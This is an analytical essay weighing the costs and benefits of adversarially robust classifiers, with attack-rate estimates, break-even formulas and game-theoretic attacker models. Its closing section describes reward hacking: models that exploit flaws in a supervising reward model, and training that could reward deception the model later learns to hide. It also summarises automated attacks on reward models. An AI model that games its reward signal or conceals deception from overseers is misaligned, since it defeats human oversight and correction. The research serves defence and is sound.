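Programs that watch network traffic for break-ins offer the clearest case against robust training. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources here and bring little benefit. Attackers can't see the model's gradients, and outsiders can't query it. The measurements that describe network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one without affecting others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against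 ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that modern detectors keep changing, which earlier assessments of the threat mostly left out.

Both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has identified a real attacker who used gradients, so the three papers are not independent evidence for it. Apruzzese and colleagues examined mainly phishing and spam. The 2026 paper also considers one type of attack practical, in which the attacker changes the traffic without knowing or querying the model. Such changes are very easy to make. The paper's argument is therefore about which defence to choose, and gives no reason to think that attackers leave these systems alone.

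Some companies offer cloud services that let customers send images to a classifier. Research papers have reported black-box attacks that succeed more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks directly on such services and found them less effective than the papers had suggested, which it attributes to common mistakes in earlier experiments. These tests did not measure how many people try to attack the services.

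**Phishing, spam and malware.** Filters for these threats exist because of attackers, so hostile inputs are routine. Google's phishing protection showed more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022, according to Miao et al. (2023). This figure doesn't measure how often attackers try to fool a classifier, because it counts warnings about all the pages Google caught, and many of those may not have been altered to evade detection. A standard model already stops plain phishing pages, so a robust model can do better only on pages altered to get past the standard one.

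Attackers who don't compute gradients may still find alterations similar to those a gradient attack finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a gradient attack on a malware detector and also considers an attacker without gradients, who tries random changes to a file, keeps the one that works best and repeats the process from there. The gradient attack differs mainly in using gradients to choose which changes to make. Testing with gradients is therefore still informative about trial-and-error attackers, though it may overstate how quickly they succeed.

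Raff and colleagues favour malware defences built on knowledge of the specific problem, which they say can be considerably more robust than general methods at a lower total cost. They cite one that remained effective for several years. Developers of malware filters may therefore have good reason to invest in robustness without adopting the adversarial training that image researchers use.

**Public chatbots.** Attackers regularly find new ways to make new models produce harmful answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

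### Does anyone know the attack rate?

Lists of incidents don't show how often deployed models are attacked. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning." These counts don't give a rate, because the database doesn't record how many inputs the systems processed without trouble. It also contains only failures that someone noticed and reported. A search finds only reports that use the chosen words, so these searches could miss a report about a phishing page with a blurred logo.

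Record-keeping has been slow to improve. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that practical standards for reporting AI security incidents were still lacking, and proposed a common way to classify the incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still listed manipulated inputs among the incidents that organisations have no clear way to detect, trace to an attacker or repair.

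In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Even if that had come true, the figure couldn't be used in the break-even calculation, which requires attacks as a share of all inputs to a model.

The phishing records come closest to giving an attack rate because they include a rough total number of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 suspicious pages among 4,600 uncertain ones. If the remaining uncertain pages contained the same proportion, there were about 200 suspicious pages in the month, or between 0.02% and 0.1% of a total somewhere between 200,000 and 900,000. The seven-step PGD network breaks even at an attack rate of 0.17% if a mistake under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

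This estimate could be far too low. It leaves out every page that fooled the detector completely, and the team searched only for imitations of the 40 most frequently targeted websites. It also comes from one month at one company, in a business that attracts attackers. A model that sorts a company's own documents probably receives far fewer attacks, and a spam filter may receive more.

Even a much higher attack rate would do little to justify training against pixel changes of up to 8/255 if the attacks consisted of blurred logos and missing names. The evidence supports a narrower claim than critics of robust models usually make. Attacks in general are common in some sectors, but there is little record of criminals using the small, calculated changes that most robust image classifiers are trained to resist.

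## Do rare but severe attacks change the answer?

A low attack rate favours a standard model only if the attacks cause limited harm. When most attacks are minor and a few are disastrous, those few can cause nearly all the harm. People who defend robust models for this reason can accept the break-even formula, but they expect a far higher cost ratio than one based on a typical attack.

Suppose that 99.9% of successful attacks do as much harm as one ordinary mistake, and that the other 0.1% do a million times as much. The average cost ratio is then

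$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 1{,}001$$

For the standard CIFAR-10 network and its counterpart trained with seven-step PGD, this ratio lowers the break-even attack rate from 14.5% to 0.017%, or about one input in 5,900. For the newer MeanSparse, the rate is about one in 12,800. Even the lowest estimate from the phishing records, 0.02% of pages, is above both rates, although training against tiny pixel changes does little to protect against blurred logos.

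A deployer could easily miss the severe attacks. At one attack per 5,900 inputs, a million inputs contain about 170 attacks, and there is an 84% chance that none of them is severe. A deployer who saw no severe attacks would assume a cost ratio of 1 and calculate a break-even rate more than 800 times too high. A deployer could just as easily overestimate the share of severe attacks. If they make up 0.01% of attacks instead of 0.1%, the break-even rate is one in 600, and few organisations have enough records to tell the two cases apart.

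Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind make a similar argument about self-driving cars in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, a car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles does more harm than good, however well it drives otherwise. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), also at DeepMind, add in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with a low average loss can still do arbitrarily badly on a single input.

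Attackers may also strike when the most is at stake. Bankers call it wrong-way risk when the amount a borrower owes tends to rise as the borrower becomes less able to pay. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. In its worked example, attacks trigger 3% of episodes but 98% of the worst 1%, and the expected loss is 2.1 times the figure from multiplying the separate averages. The example illustrates a mechanism and doesn't measure real losses, but it shows why a deployer should estimate the harm from attacks people would choose to make, rather than from a wrong answer on a typical input.

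### One attack on many copies

A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens every room and share the method with people who have no skill. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2017) compares the first kind of risk to house fires, which strike one home at a time, and the second to floods, which hit the whole town or nobody. Unlike floods, these attacks come from people who look for such flaws. In Schneier's example, driverless cars are much safer than human drivers but can suddenly lose that advantage.

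The same could happen with AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a few general-purpose models, so a single vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once.

Reusing one model doesn't by itself raise the expected loss. If 1,000 companies use copies of the same model, and each faces a 0.1% chance per year of an attack that costs $1 million, the expected total loss is $1 million a year whether the copies fail separately or together. The total will almost never exceed $10 million in a year if they fail separately, but if one flaw breaks them all, there is a 0.1% chance each year of losing $1 billion.

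The break-even formula gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only averages. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore requires at least one stress scenario for any system with authority to act at scale, even if its expected loss is low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that insurers must also hold more capital against losses that vary more, even when the expected loss is the same, so a deployer may have to pay more for insurance than the expected loss alone would justify.

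If 1,000 users run the same robust model, an evasion that works on one copy works on the others, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out. Adversarial training makes the first successful evasion harder to find, but an attacker who finds it once can use it against every copy.

Using different models might limit the damage better, provided they don't share weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure how many distinct attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models. When they trained the models on the outputs of one shared "teacher" model, it took fewer attacks. In a test with handwritten digits, this happened even though each model's own resistance to attacks did not noticeably change. A buyer who tests only one model would therefore miss the shared weakness.

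### Losses that nobody can recover

A bank can survive a thousand small frauds a year, but later profits can't help a company that has already gone bankrupt or a person who has died. For this kind of harm, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proposes only prevention, not a financial buffer.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) takes the idea furthest by treating ruin as irreversible and its harm as effectively infinite. Any nonzero probability of ruin then outweighs every finite benefit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

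This reasoning can't settle the choice between two models, because a robust model can fail too. If both have some chance of causing ruin, both have an infinite expected loss. The deployer can only compare how likely each is to cause ruin, which again depends on the attack rate, the robust accuracy and the mistakes on ordinary inputs.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, sets a more practical standard in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It would count robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It would tolerate attackers who trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade, or who temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as the damage isn't permanent and the attackers eventually run out of exploits.

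Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the average loss under attack, and the usual loss function gives the same weight to mistaking a cat for a dog as to mistaking a cyclist for empty road. A developer who wants to prevent catastrophes would have to give dangerous mistakes more weight and separately measure how often attacks cause them.

### When the attacker can try again

The example with the million-fold losses assumes that a robust model stops severe attacks as often as harmless ones. That is probably too generous, because someone who stands to gain a fortune will make more than one attempt. If each attempt uses a different picture and the attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who makes k attempts against a model with robust accuracy r succeeds at least once with probability

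$$1 - r^{k}$$

The table shows how the break-even rate in the example changes if only the severe attackers make repeated attempts. All of one attacker's attempts count as a single attack.

| Attempts by each severe attacker | Success against the PGD network | Break-even rate | Success against MeanSparse | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 1 in 5,900 | 25% | 1 in 12,800 |
| 3 | 90% | 1 in 1,250 | 57% | 1 in 7,200 |
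| 10 | 99.96% | 1 in 12 | 94% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1 in 7 | almost 100% | 1 in 14 |

After ten attempts, the older network has lost most of its advantage. After a hundred, the severe attacks succeed against either model, so they no longer affect the choice, and both break-even rates return to their values at equal harms.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. An attacker who must use one particular picture gains less from repeated attempts, because a strong attack has already searched the permitted changes to it. An attacker who can choose any picture may do better than the table suggests by starting with those the model is more likely to misclassify.

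Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, tested how much longer human attackers need against an adversarially trained model (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The team built a story generator with a classifier meant to block any sentence in which a character gets hurt. An injury that got through stood in for a catastrophe. Contractors tried to write injury sentences that the classifier would miss, and the team trained it on the ones that worked.

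Without help, the contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With a tool that suggested replacement words, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. The remaining failures were also milder, with more injuries implied than described, so the worst outcomes may have become rarer than the times alone suggest. But an extra 13 or 24 minutes would not stop an attacker who expected to gain much.

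The training had no measurable effect on ordinary performance. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary test data, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. The improvement therefore would not have shown up in an ordinary test. The strict filter took extra computing both before and after the training, because it rejected 50% to 60% of the proposed sentences and the generator had to write at least two for each one the filter kept.

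### Limits, monitoring and guarantees

Limiting the number of attempts restores part of the benefit. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) suggests that defending a model may be practical if its owner never releases it and attackers get few or no queries. With three attempts, the attacker in the table fails against MeanSparse 43% of the time. But the limit has to apply to each person rather than each account, because someone who can open 50 accounts gets 50 times as many attempts. The limit also does nothing against an attacker who has a copy of the model, since they can test pictures on the copy and submit only the one that works.

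Monitoring can help more than a fixed limit. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that after each failed attempt there is a probability d that someone notices and stops the attacker for good. The attacker's overall chance of success is

$$\frac{s}{s + d(1-s)}$$

Against a model with 75% robust accuracy, s is 0.25. The attacker succeeds 77% of the time if staff catch one failed attempt in ten, 40% if they catch half, and 27% if they catch nine in ten. Against a standard model, the first attempt succeeds, so staff have no failed attempt to catch. Monitoring and robustness therefore work better together than either alone. If staff catch half of the failed attempts, MeanSparse breaks even in the example at about one attack in 10,000 inputs, close to the figure for a single attempt.

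A certified guarantee covers every change to a picture within a set limit, so repeated attacks on that picture within the limit will all fail. But certified defences can't give a guarantee for every picture. According to FAR.AI, one such defence, DensePure, certifies 77.8% of ImageNet pictures against small changes and 54.6% against changes three times as large. An attacker who can choose the picture will look for one without a guarantee. The deployer could send uncertified pictures to a person, but that would mean checking more than a fifth of all pictures by hand. DensePure also got 84% of unaltered pictures right, while the best standard model got 91%.

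Capping the loss may be simpler than any of these. A bank could require human approval for large payments. If that cut the cost of the worst attack from a million times that of an ordinary mistake to 1,000 times, the average cost ratio in the example would fall from 1,001 to 2, and the older robust network would break even at an attack rate of 7.8%. FAR.AI also sees only modest progress in making models robust and is more hopeful about designs that stay safe when a model inside them fails.

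### Severe mistakes without an attacker

The example also assumes that ordinary mistakes are never disastrous. That is reasonable for a photo-sorting app, but a car can kill someone by misreading a road sign that nobody has tampered with. Hendrycks and colleagues list stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden or displayed on LED panels, and others that a driver should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt. A missed tumour does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused the error.

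A robust model makes more ordinary mistakes, and some of those extra mistakes are severe. In the table, the attacks are the same as before and the networks are the older pair, but some ordinary mistakes are a million times as harmful as the rest.

| Share of ordinary mistakes that are severe | Average cost ratio | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 1 in 3,000 |
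| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 7 |

In the last row, a mistake is just as likely to be severe with or without an attacker, so rare disasters give no reason to prefer the robust model. The choice depends on how much more likely a successful attack is to cause a disaster than an ordinary mistake is. Lechner and colleagues saw extra false activations after adversarial training, and for a robot that may injure someone when it wrongly switches itself on, these could be a greater danger than attacks.

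Neither kind of image classifier is close to the reliability that safety engineers demand. International standards for vehicles allow roughly one life-threatening failure in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. When researchers tested a wide range of defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, every combination fell short of such limits by several orders of magnitude. The exact gap is not very informative, because they attacked only 100 pictures per test and counted failures per second of processor time, which makes a faster computer look less safe. But both kinds of classifier also fail too often on unaltered pictures. The best standard model mislabels about one CIFAR-10 picture in 200, and MeanSparse about one in 16. At one picture a second, the standard model would make a mistake about every three minutes and MeanSparse about every 16 seconds. A safe vehicle therefore needs other sensors and safeguards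 whichever model it uses.

Deployers can also search a standard model for rare failures, which can be far quicker than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting conditions would make a simulated agent fail. The training data came from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often. For a simulated car, the search typically found a crash within 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, it took 33 runs instead of 110,000. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

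### Where severe attacks justify a robust model

The argument from severe attacks is strongest when ordinary mistakes are easy to correct, a successful attack can do enormous harm, and the attacker gets few chances. A bank's model for approving large transfers can meet all three conditions. A customer whose transfer is wrongly blocked can phone the bank, while stolen money may be gone for good, as Raff and colleagues accept in their loan example. The bank can also limit an attacker's chances by closing an account after a suspicious attempt. Even so, the bank should first check whether requiring human approval above a certain amount would protect it at a lower cost.

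Classifiers that block chatbot requests for help with chemical or biological weapons also fit. On ordinary requests, their mistake is usually to block a harmless chemistry question. The harm they are meant to prevent could be irreversible, and the provider can watch for repeated attempts.

In driving and medical diagnosis, a robust model makes sense if attacks are much more likely than ordinary mistakes to be fatal, or if the defence causes almost no extra mistakes. Otherwise, the model that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary roads or scans will probably save more lives, even if an attack on it could cause a disaster.

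Antivirus software is a harder case, and Raff and colleagues accept that it needs robust methods. Customers receive the model itself, and some of them are attackers. They can test as many files as they like in private, then use one that succeeds on every computer that runs the product. A detector that stops 75% of attempts would only delay them, so the company would need either a far more robust detector or a way to update every copy before the attack spreads.

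## What if attackers adapt or become more common?

A low attack rate today may not last. People attack a model when they expect to gain from it, and the possible gain grows as companies give the model more valuable work. The rate also depends on the defence, because a model that is easy to fool attracts more attempts. The few figures on current attack rates could therefore be a poor guide to the rates over the years a model will be in use. How much this matters depends on what is holding attackers back now and whether that could change.

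### When attacking pays

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender picks a standard or a robust model. The attacker decides whether to attack the inputs under their control, which make up at most a share r_max of all inputs. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do.

If an attack succeeds with probability s, the attacker's expected profit per attacked input is

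$$s\,R_{+} - (1-s)\,R_{-} - O$$

where R₊ is the gain from a success, R₋ is the loss from a failure (a fine, for example) and O is the cost of making the attack. The profit is positive whenever

$$s > \mu = \frac{O + R_{-}}{R_{+} + R_{-}}$$

Suppose an attack costs 1 cent to make, a success brings $10 and a failure costs nothing more. Attacking then pays if more than 0.1% of attempts succeed (the threshold μ), so it pays even against a model that stops 99.8% of them. Samsinger and colleagues expect real thresholds to be close to zero, because making an attack takes little computing and most offenders go unpunished.

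No current robust model would discourage such an attacker. About 54% of attacks succeed against the seven-step PGD network on CIFAR-10 and about 25% against MeanSparse. Attacks on MeanSparse would be unprofitable only if each failure cost the attacker more than about a third of what a success earns. For the PGD network, a failure would have to cost more than a success earns.

A rational attacker with a threshold near zero attacks every input within reach, so the attack rate equals r_max. Attacks can therefore be rare in this game only if attackers control few of the inputs. The defender's threshold is then the break-even rate at equal harms, Δa/(Δa + Δr), and the standard model is better as long as r_max does not exceed it. Samsinger and colleagues put this threshold at about 17% for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. Among networks from free adversarial training, the one trained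 with eight repeats of each batch does better than the one trained with two only when the attack rate is above about 30%.

Samsinger and colleagues suggest that attackers may control as little as 1% of inputs in practice. At that rate, a defender should use the standard model, even though the attacker strikes at every opportunity. But this result assumes that every mistake does the same harm, which Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. At the same 1% rate, the robust PGD network becomes the better choice once a mistake under attack does about 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

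It makes sense for deployers to track what outsiders can reach as well as how often they have attacked. A company that opens an internal document sorter to its customers may suddenly raise r_max from almost nothing to a large share, and it could not have predicted this from records of past attacks.

A low attack rate can also be misleading when punishment is heavy. If μ lies between the attack success rates for the two models, attacking is worthwhile against the standard model but not against the robust one. Attackers then stay away while the defender uses the robust model, which makes the standard model look better, but they return when the defender switches to it. If attackers control enough inputs, the game's only equilibrium has both players choosing at random, with an attack rate equal to the break-even rate. Samsinger and colleagues consider this balance too unstable to matter much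 in practice.

Still, a lack of attacks on a robust model doesn't show that a standard one would be safe, because the robust model may be deterring attackers. If the PGD network deterred every attacker, it would be worth using once attacks would make up 7.2% of a standard model's inputs, rather than 14.5%.

### What keeps cheap attacks rare

Researchers have found little evidence of criminals using gradients, which is odd if attacking is almost always profitable. One likely reason is the cost of getting started. An attacker may have to study the target, build a substitute model and hire someone with the right skills. Samsinger and colleagues assume that attackers pay these initial costs whether or not they attack, so the costs don't affect the decision, but real criminals can avoid them by never starting.

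Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 on preparation and earns $10 from each success. To recover the money, they need to attack 5,000 inputs on a standard model that fails every time, about 9,200 on the PGD network and about 20,200 on MeanSparse. If software cuts the preparation cost to $500, those numbers fall to 50, 92 and 202, and targets that were too small to be worth attacking become profitable. Even MeanSparse, which requires about four times as many inputs as the standard model, offsets only a small part of that hundredfold drop.

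AI is already automating part of this preparation. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with eight billion weights to find weaknesses in reward models, which score the answers of other language models. The trained model had no human hints about where to look. It fooled three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion weights, more than 80% of the time. In a simulated test, it succeeded on every prompt with four attempts per prompt, while two older automated methods with 50 attempts each succeeded on 19% and 0%.

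During training, this attacker could get scores from the target for an unlimited number of answers. Someone attacking a commercial service would often have a query limit and would not see scores. The experiment therefore shows that attackers are coming to need less expertise, but not that they need less access.

The attacker in the 2021 game could only choose whether to attack. In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended the game to any number of options for each player and to attackers with full, partial or no knowledge of the model. They measured accuracy, robustness and computing costs for 300 combinations of models and attacks. Some attacks that need little computing, and that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice, were sensible choices for an attacker. These include a universal perturbation, which is a single change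 that fools a model on many different pictures, and an attack that takes only a few steps on a substitute model.

Merkle and colleagues conclude that a rational defender would hide as much of the system as possible. Secrecy makes attacks harder to prepare without lowering the model's clean accuracy, but it gives no protection once the model leaks.

### Attackers who want a particular mistake

Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who benefits from any wrong answer, but most real attackers want particular wrong answers. A seller wants a product to look more expensive, and an impostor wants a higher security clearance. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) argues that defending against mistakes no attacker wants to cause makes a model less accurate than it needs to be.

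A table u(y, y′) can describe an attacker by listing its gain from making the model label an input of class y as y′. The attacker picks the permitted change to the input that brings the largest gain. An ordinary worst-case attacker gains 1 from every wrong label, while a self-interested one may gain only from making the model label a "stop" sign as "yield".

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network got 45.5% of pictures right against the worst-case attacker. It averaged 58.5% against attackers with three useful wrong labels for each class, and 69.9% against those with only one. It got 79.8% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 93.1% for a standard network.

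Self-interested attackers do less damage to the robust network, but they can still defeat a standard one. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested attackers who gain only from drastic errors, such as the network mistaking an animal for a vehicle, and the standard network failed every time. They then trained a network against only these attackers, a method they call strategic training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against attackers who want drastic changes | Accuracy against worst-case attackers |
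|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

Strategic training reduces clean accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 13.3 for adversarial training, and protects better against the attackers it is designed for. If an error on a clean input and a successful attack are equally harmful, strategic training breaks even when 9.8% of inputs come from these attackers, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training. Someone who knows what attackers want can therefore justify a defence at a lower attack rate.

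The advantage of strategic training depends on which mistakes the attackers want. When they gained from making the model confuse similar classes, such as dogs and cats, strategic training raised accuracy under attack by only 2.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9. The break-even rate was about 21% with either method. Worst-case attacks mostly cause these same confusions, so ordinary adversarial training already concentrates on them. On road signs, strategic training did better on both measures for both kinds of attacker.

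A deployer can also guess the attacker's motive wrong. The strategic network in the table does 12 points worse than the adversarially trained one against an attacker who is satisfied with any mistake. Ehrenberg and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing other possible motives into the training, but when the guess is as wrong as it can be, the mixture still protects less than adversarial training. This is a weakness if attackers adapt, because their motives can change along with their methods. Strategic training is most convincing where the task makes the motive clear, as in fraud detection, where nobody gains by having an honest payment blocked.

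### Robust models as tools for attackers

An attacker who can't see inside a model can alter pictures to fool a substitute, and those pictures may also fool the target. In *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), robust substitutes worked better for this than standard ones. The team trained 36 network designs adversarially, built attacks on small networks and tested them on larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures.

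Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran a broader test with nine attacks and 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. The table shows the accuracy remaining in the first study and the percentage points of accuracy lost in the second.

| Substitute → target | Accuracy left, ImageNet (Awad and colleagues) | Points lost, ImageNet (Fenaux and colleagues) | Points lost, CIFAR-10 (Fenaux and colleagues) |
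|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 32.9% | 33.3 | 71.4 |
| Robust → standard | 26.6% | 7.1 | 19.3 |
| Standard → robust | 48.1% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Robust → robust | 13.2% | 4.0 | 8.1 |

Both studies found that a robust substitute works better than a standard one against a robust target. In Mądry and colleagues' early results, too, attacks built on a robust copy fooled the robust network more often than attacks built on a standard one. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches different networks similar features, which gives them a shared weakness.

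The findings conflict on whether robust substitutes work better against standard targets. Awad and colleagues found them somewhat better there as well, while Fenaux and colleagues found them far worse. The findings also conflict on which target is safer when the attacker picks the better substitute. Awad and colleagues measured 13.2% accuracy for robust targets and 26.6% for standard ones, but Fenaux and colleagues found that robust CIFAR-10 models lost 8.1 points and standard ones lost 71.4.

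The size of the allowed changes probably explains much of the difference. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the leaderboard's limit for ImageNet, and used a single attack chosen because it transfers well. The broader study is the better guide for attacks within the usual limit, and robust models were well ahead in it.

Robust models may nevertheless protect less as they become more common. While most targets are standard models, attackers have good reason to build attacks on standard substitutes, and these attacks barely affect a robust model. Once robust targets are common, attackers have reason to switch to robust substitutes, which anyone can download from a public leaderboard. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, switching to a robust substitute roughly triples the accuracy a robust model loses. A deployer who tests a robust model only with attacks built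 on standard models will therefore overestimate its protection.

Hiding that a model is robust helps the defender very little. Fenaux and colleagues calculated that knowing this improves an attack by less than half a percentage point on average. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. If secrecy helps, as Merkle and colleagues conclude, the benefit must come from hiding other information.

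### Should a deployer act now or wait?

Raff and colleagues think that most applications may not immediately need a robust model. Waiting also has a benefit, because robust models are improving. MeanSparse breaks even at about half the attack rate required for the much older PGD network to do so, so a deployer who waits may get more protection with a smaller loss of accuracy.

The risk of waiting to adopt a robust model depends on how long the current one will stay in use. Suppose a mistake under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and attacks start at 0.02% of inputs and double every year. The PGD network breaks even with the standard one when attacks reach 0.17% of inputs. A deployer who can replace the model at any time should use the standard one for about three years and then switch. A model built into a car or a medical device may be impossible to replace, so the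 choice depends on the average attack rate over its lifetime. In this example, that average passes 0.17% if the device stays in use for about five years, which makes a robust model the better choice from the start. The doubling is an assumption, but a device maker has to assume something about future attack rates.

Replacing a model may take longer than fixing ordinary software. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a short code patch can't make a machine-learning system free of errors, because its behaviour comes from learned weights rather than written instructions. Finding out who needs the fix is also harder. Defenders can tell whether ordinary software has a vulnerability without exploiting it. *Securing AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says this is less true of machine-learning systems, which are more often tailored to their users. Each deployer may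 have to attack their own model to learn whether it is vulnerable.

A delay in switching models is more harmful if attacks come in waves. Suppose the attack rate is normally 0.02% but jumps to 5% when someone publishes a working attack, with the same harms as before. Using a standard model for one day of the wave then does as much extra harm as using the PGD network for 32 quiet days. If switching takes two weeks, waiting for a wave before switching is the better policy only if waves are more than about 15 months apart, but that threshold falls to about a month if switching takes one day.

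A deployer can get most of the benefit of waiting by training and testing a robust model in advance and keeping it in reserve. For a small image classifier, that might cost a few hundred dollars in computing, plus staff time. The plan fails if nobody notices the wave of attacks, and practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey had little idea whether they would notice an attack. It also fails if the reserve model can't resist the new type of attack.

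Hendrycks and colleagues warn against postponing safety research, since people who start early have time for careful design and testing. That is a good reason to develop robust models before anyone needs them, but a company can keep using a standard model in the meantime.

### Reward models under constant attack

Developers of language models face a case in which attacks are part of normal operation. To train a model on human preferences, they first collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then adjust the language model to earn higher scores, usually by maximising

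$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right)$$

R(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty that grows as the language model π moves away from its starting version π₀, and β sets its strength.

Training therefore searches constantly for answers with higher scores. Some of these answers are better, but others score higher by exploiting a mistake in the reward model. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone intending an attack. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI argues that many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on one model to supervise another in this way, and would fail if the supervised model learned to exploit its supervisor. It rates the risk as high when developers train the model on the supervisor's score, and as low to medium when they use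 the supervisor only to audit the model.

Greater ability may not protect the supervisor. Researchers at FAR.AI trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The team found these answers by training the attacking model to write responses that the target reward model scored above its usual average but a second reward model scored very low. They then added about 1,000 of these responses to the target's training data as examples of bad answers, which took no extra human labelling.

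After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. Developers could train a language model against the improved reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, and the resulting language models were better. In this case, robustness improved ordinary performance. But the team stopped when its own attack failed, and a different attack might still have succeeded.

A language model in normal training also fools the reward model far less often than one built to attack it. In the simulated test, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model for three times the optimal length. Its answers fooled the reward model on 7.6% of test prompts, or 1.3% counting only answers that were truly among the worst. The purpose-built attacker succeeded on all the test prompts. Even so, 1.3% is far higher than the rate the phishing records suggest for criminals, and it arose without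 anyone intending harm.

Some safety researchers doubt that reward models need to be robust. The penalty in the formula already keeps the language model close to its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable. Developers can also keep asking people to rate the newest answers. If the language model finds a flaw in the reward model, the ratings expose it and developers correct it in the next version. The reward model then only has to be right about the language model's current answers, and poor robustness just means that developers need more ratings.

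Defenders of the argument answer that if people had to correct almost every flaw separately, they could need an enormous number of extra ratings. A strong penalty also limits how much the language model can learn, which matters more when developers want it to do things its starting version couldn't do.

People also disagree about how much harm a hacked reward model does. If it rewards gibberish, developers will notice that the product is useless and have a commercial reason to fix it. The more worrying possibility is that training rewards deception for a while, and later corrections teach the model to hide it better instead of removing it. Some developers train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this may only move the problem inside the language model.

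The objections are strongest where people can judge the answers, because fresh ratings can provide much of the protection that a robust reward model would. They are much weaker for a long computer program or a scientific argument that the raters can't check. An answer that the reward model wrongly scores highly may fool the raters too, and their ratings would then reinforce the mistake.

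## Do robust models learn better representations?

Some defenders of robust training say that a model trained to resist attacks learns more useful things about its inputs. If that made it at least as accurate as a standard model on ordinary inputs, the loss of clean accuracy, Δa, would be zero or less. Leaving aside the computing needed to train it, the robust model would then be worth having even if nobody attacked it.

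A neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer computes a label from that list. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network trained on one task, often ImageNet classification, and reuses it for a new task with fewer pictures. The developer can freeze the network and train only a new last layer, or train all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning.

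### The transfer experiments of 2020

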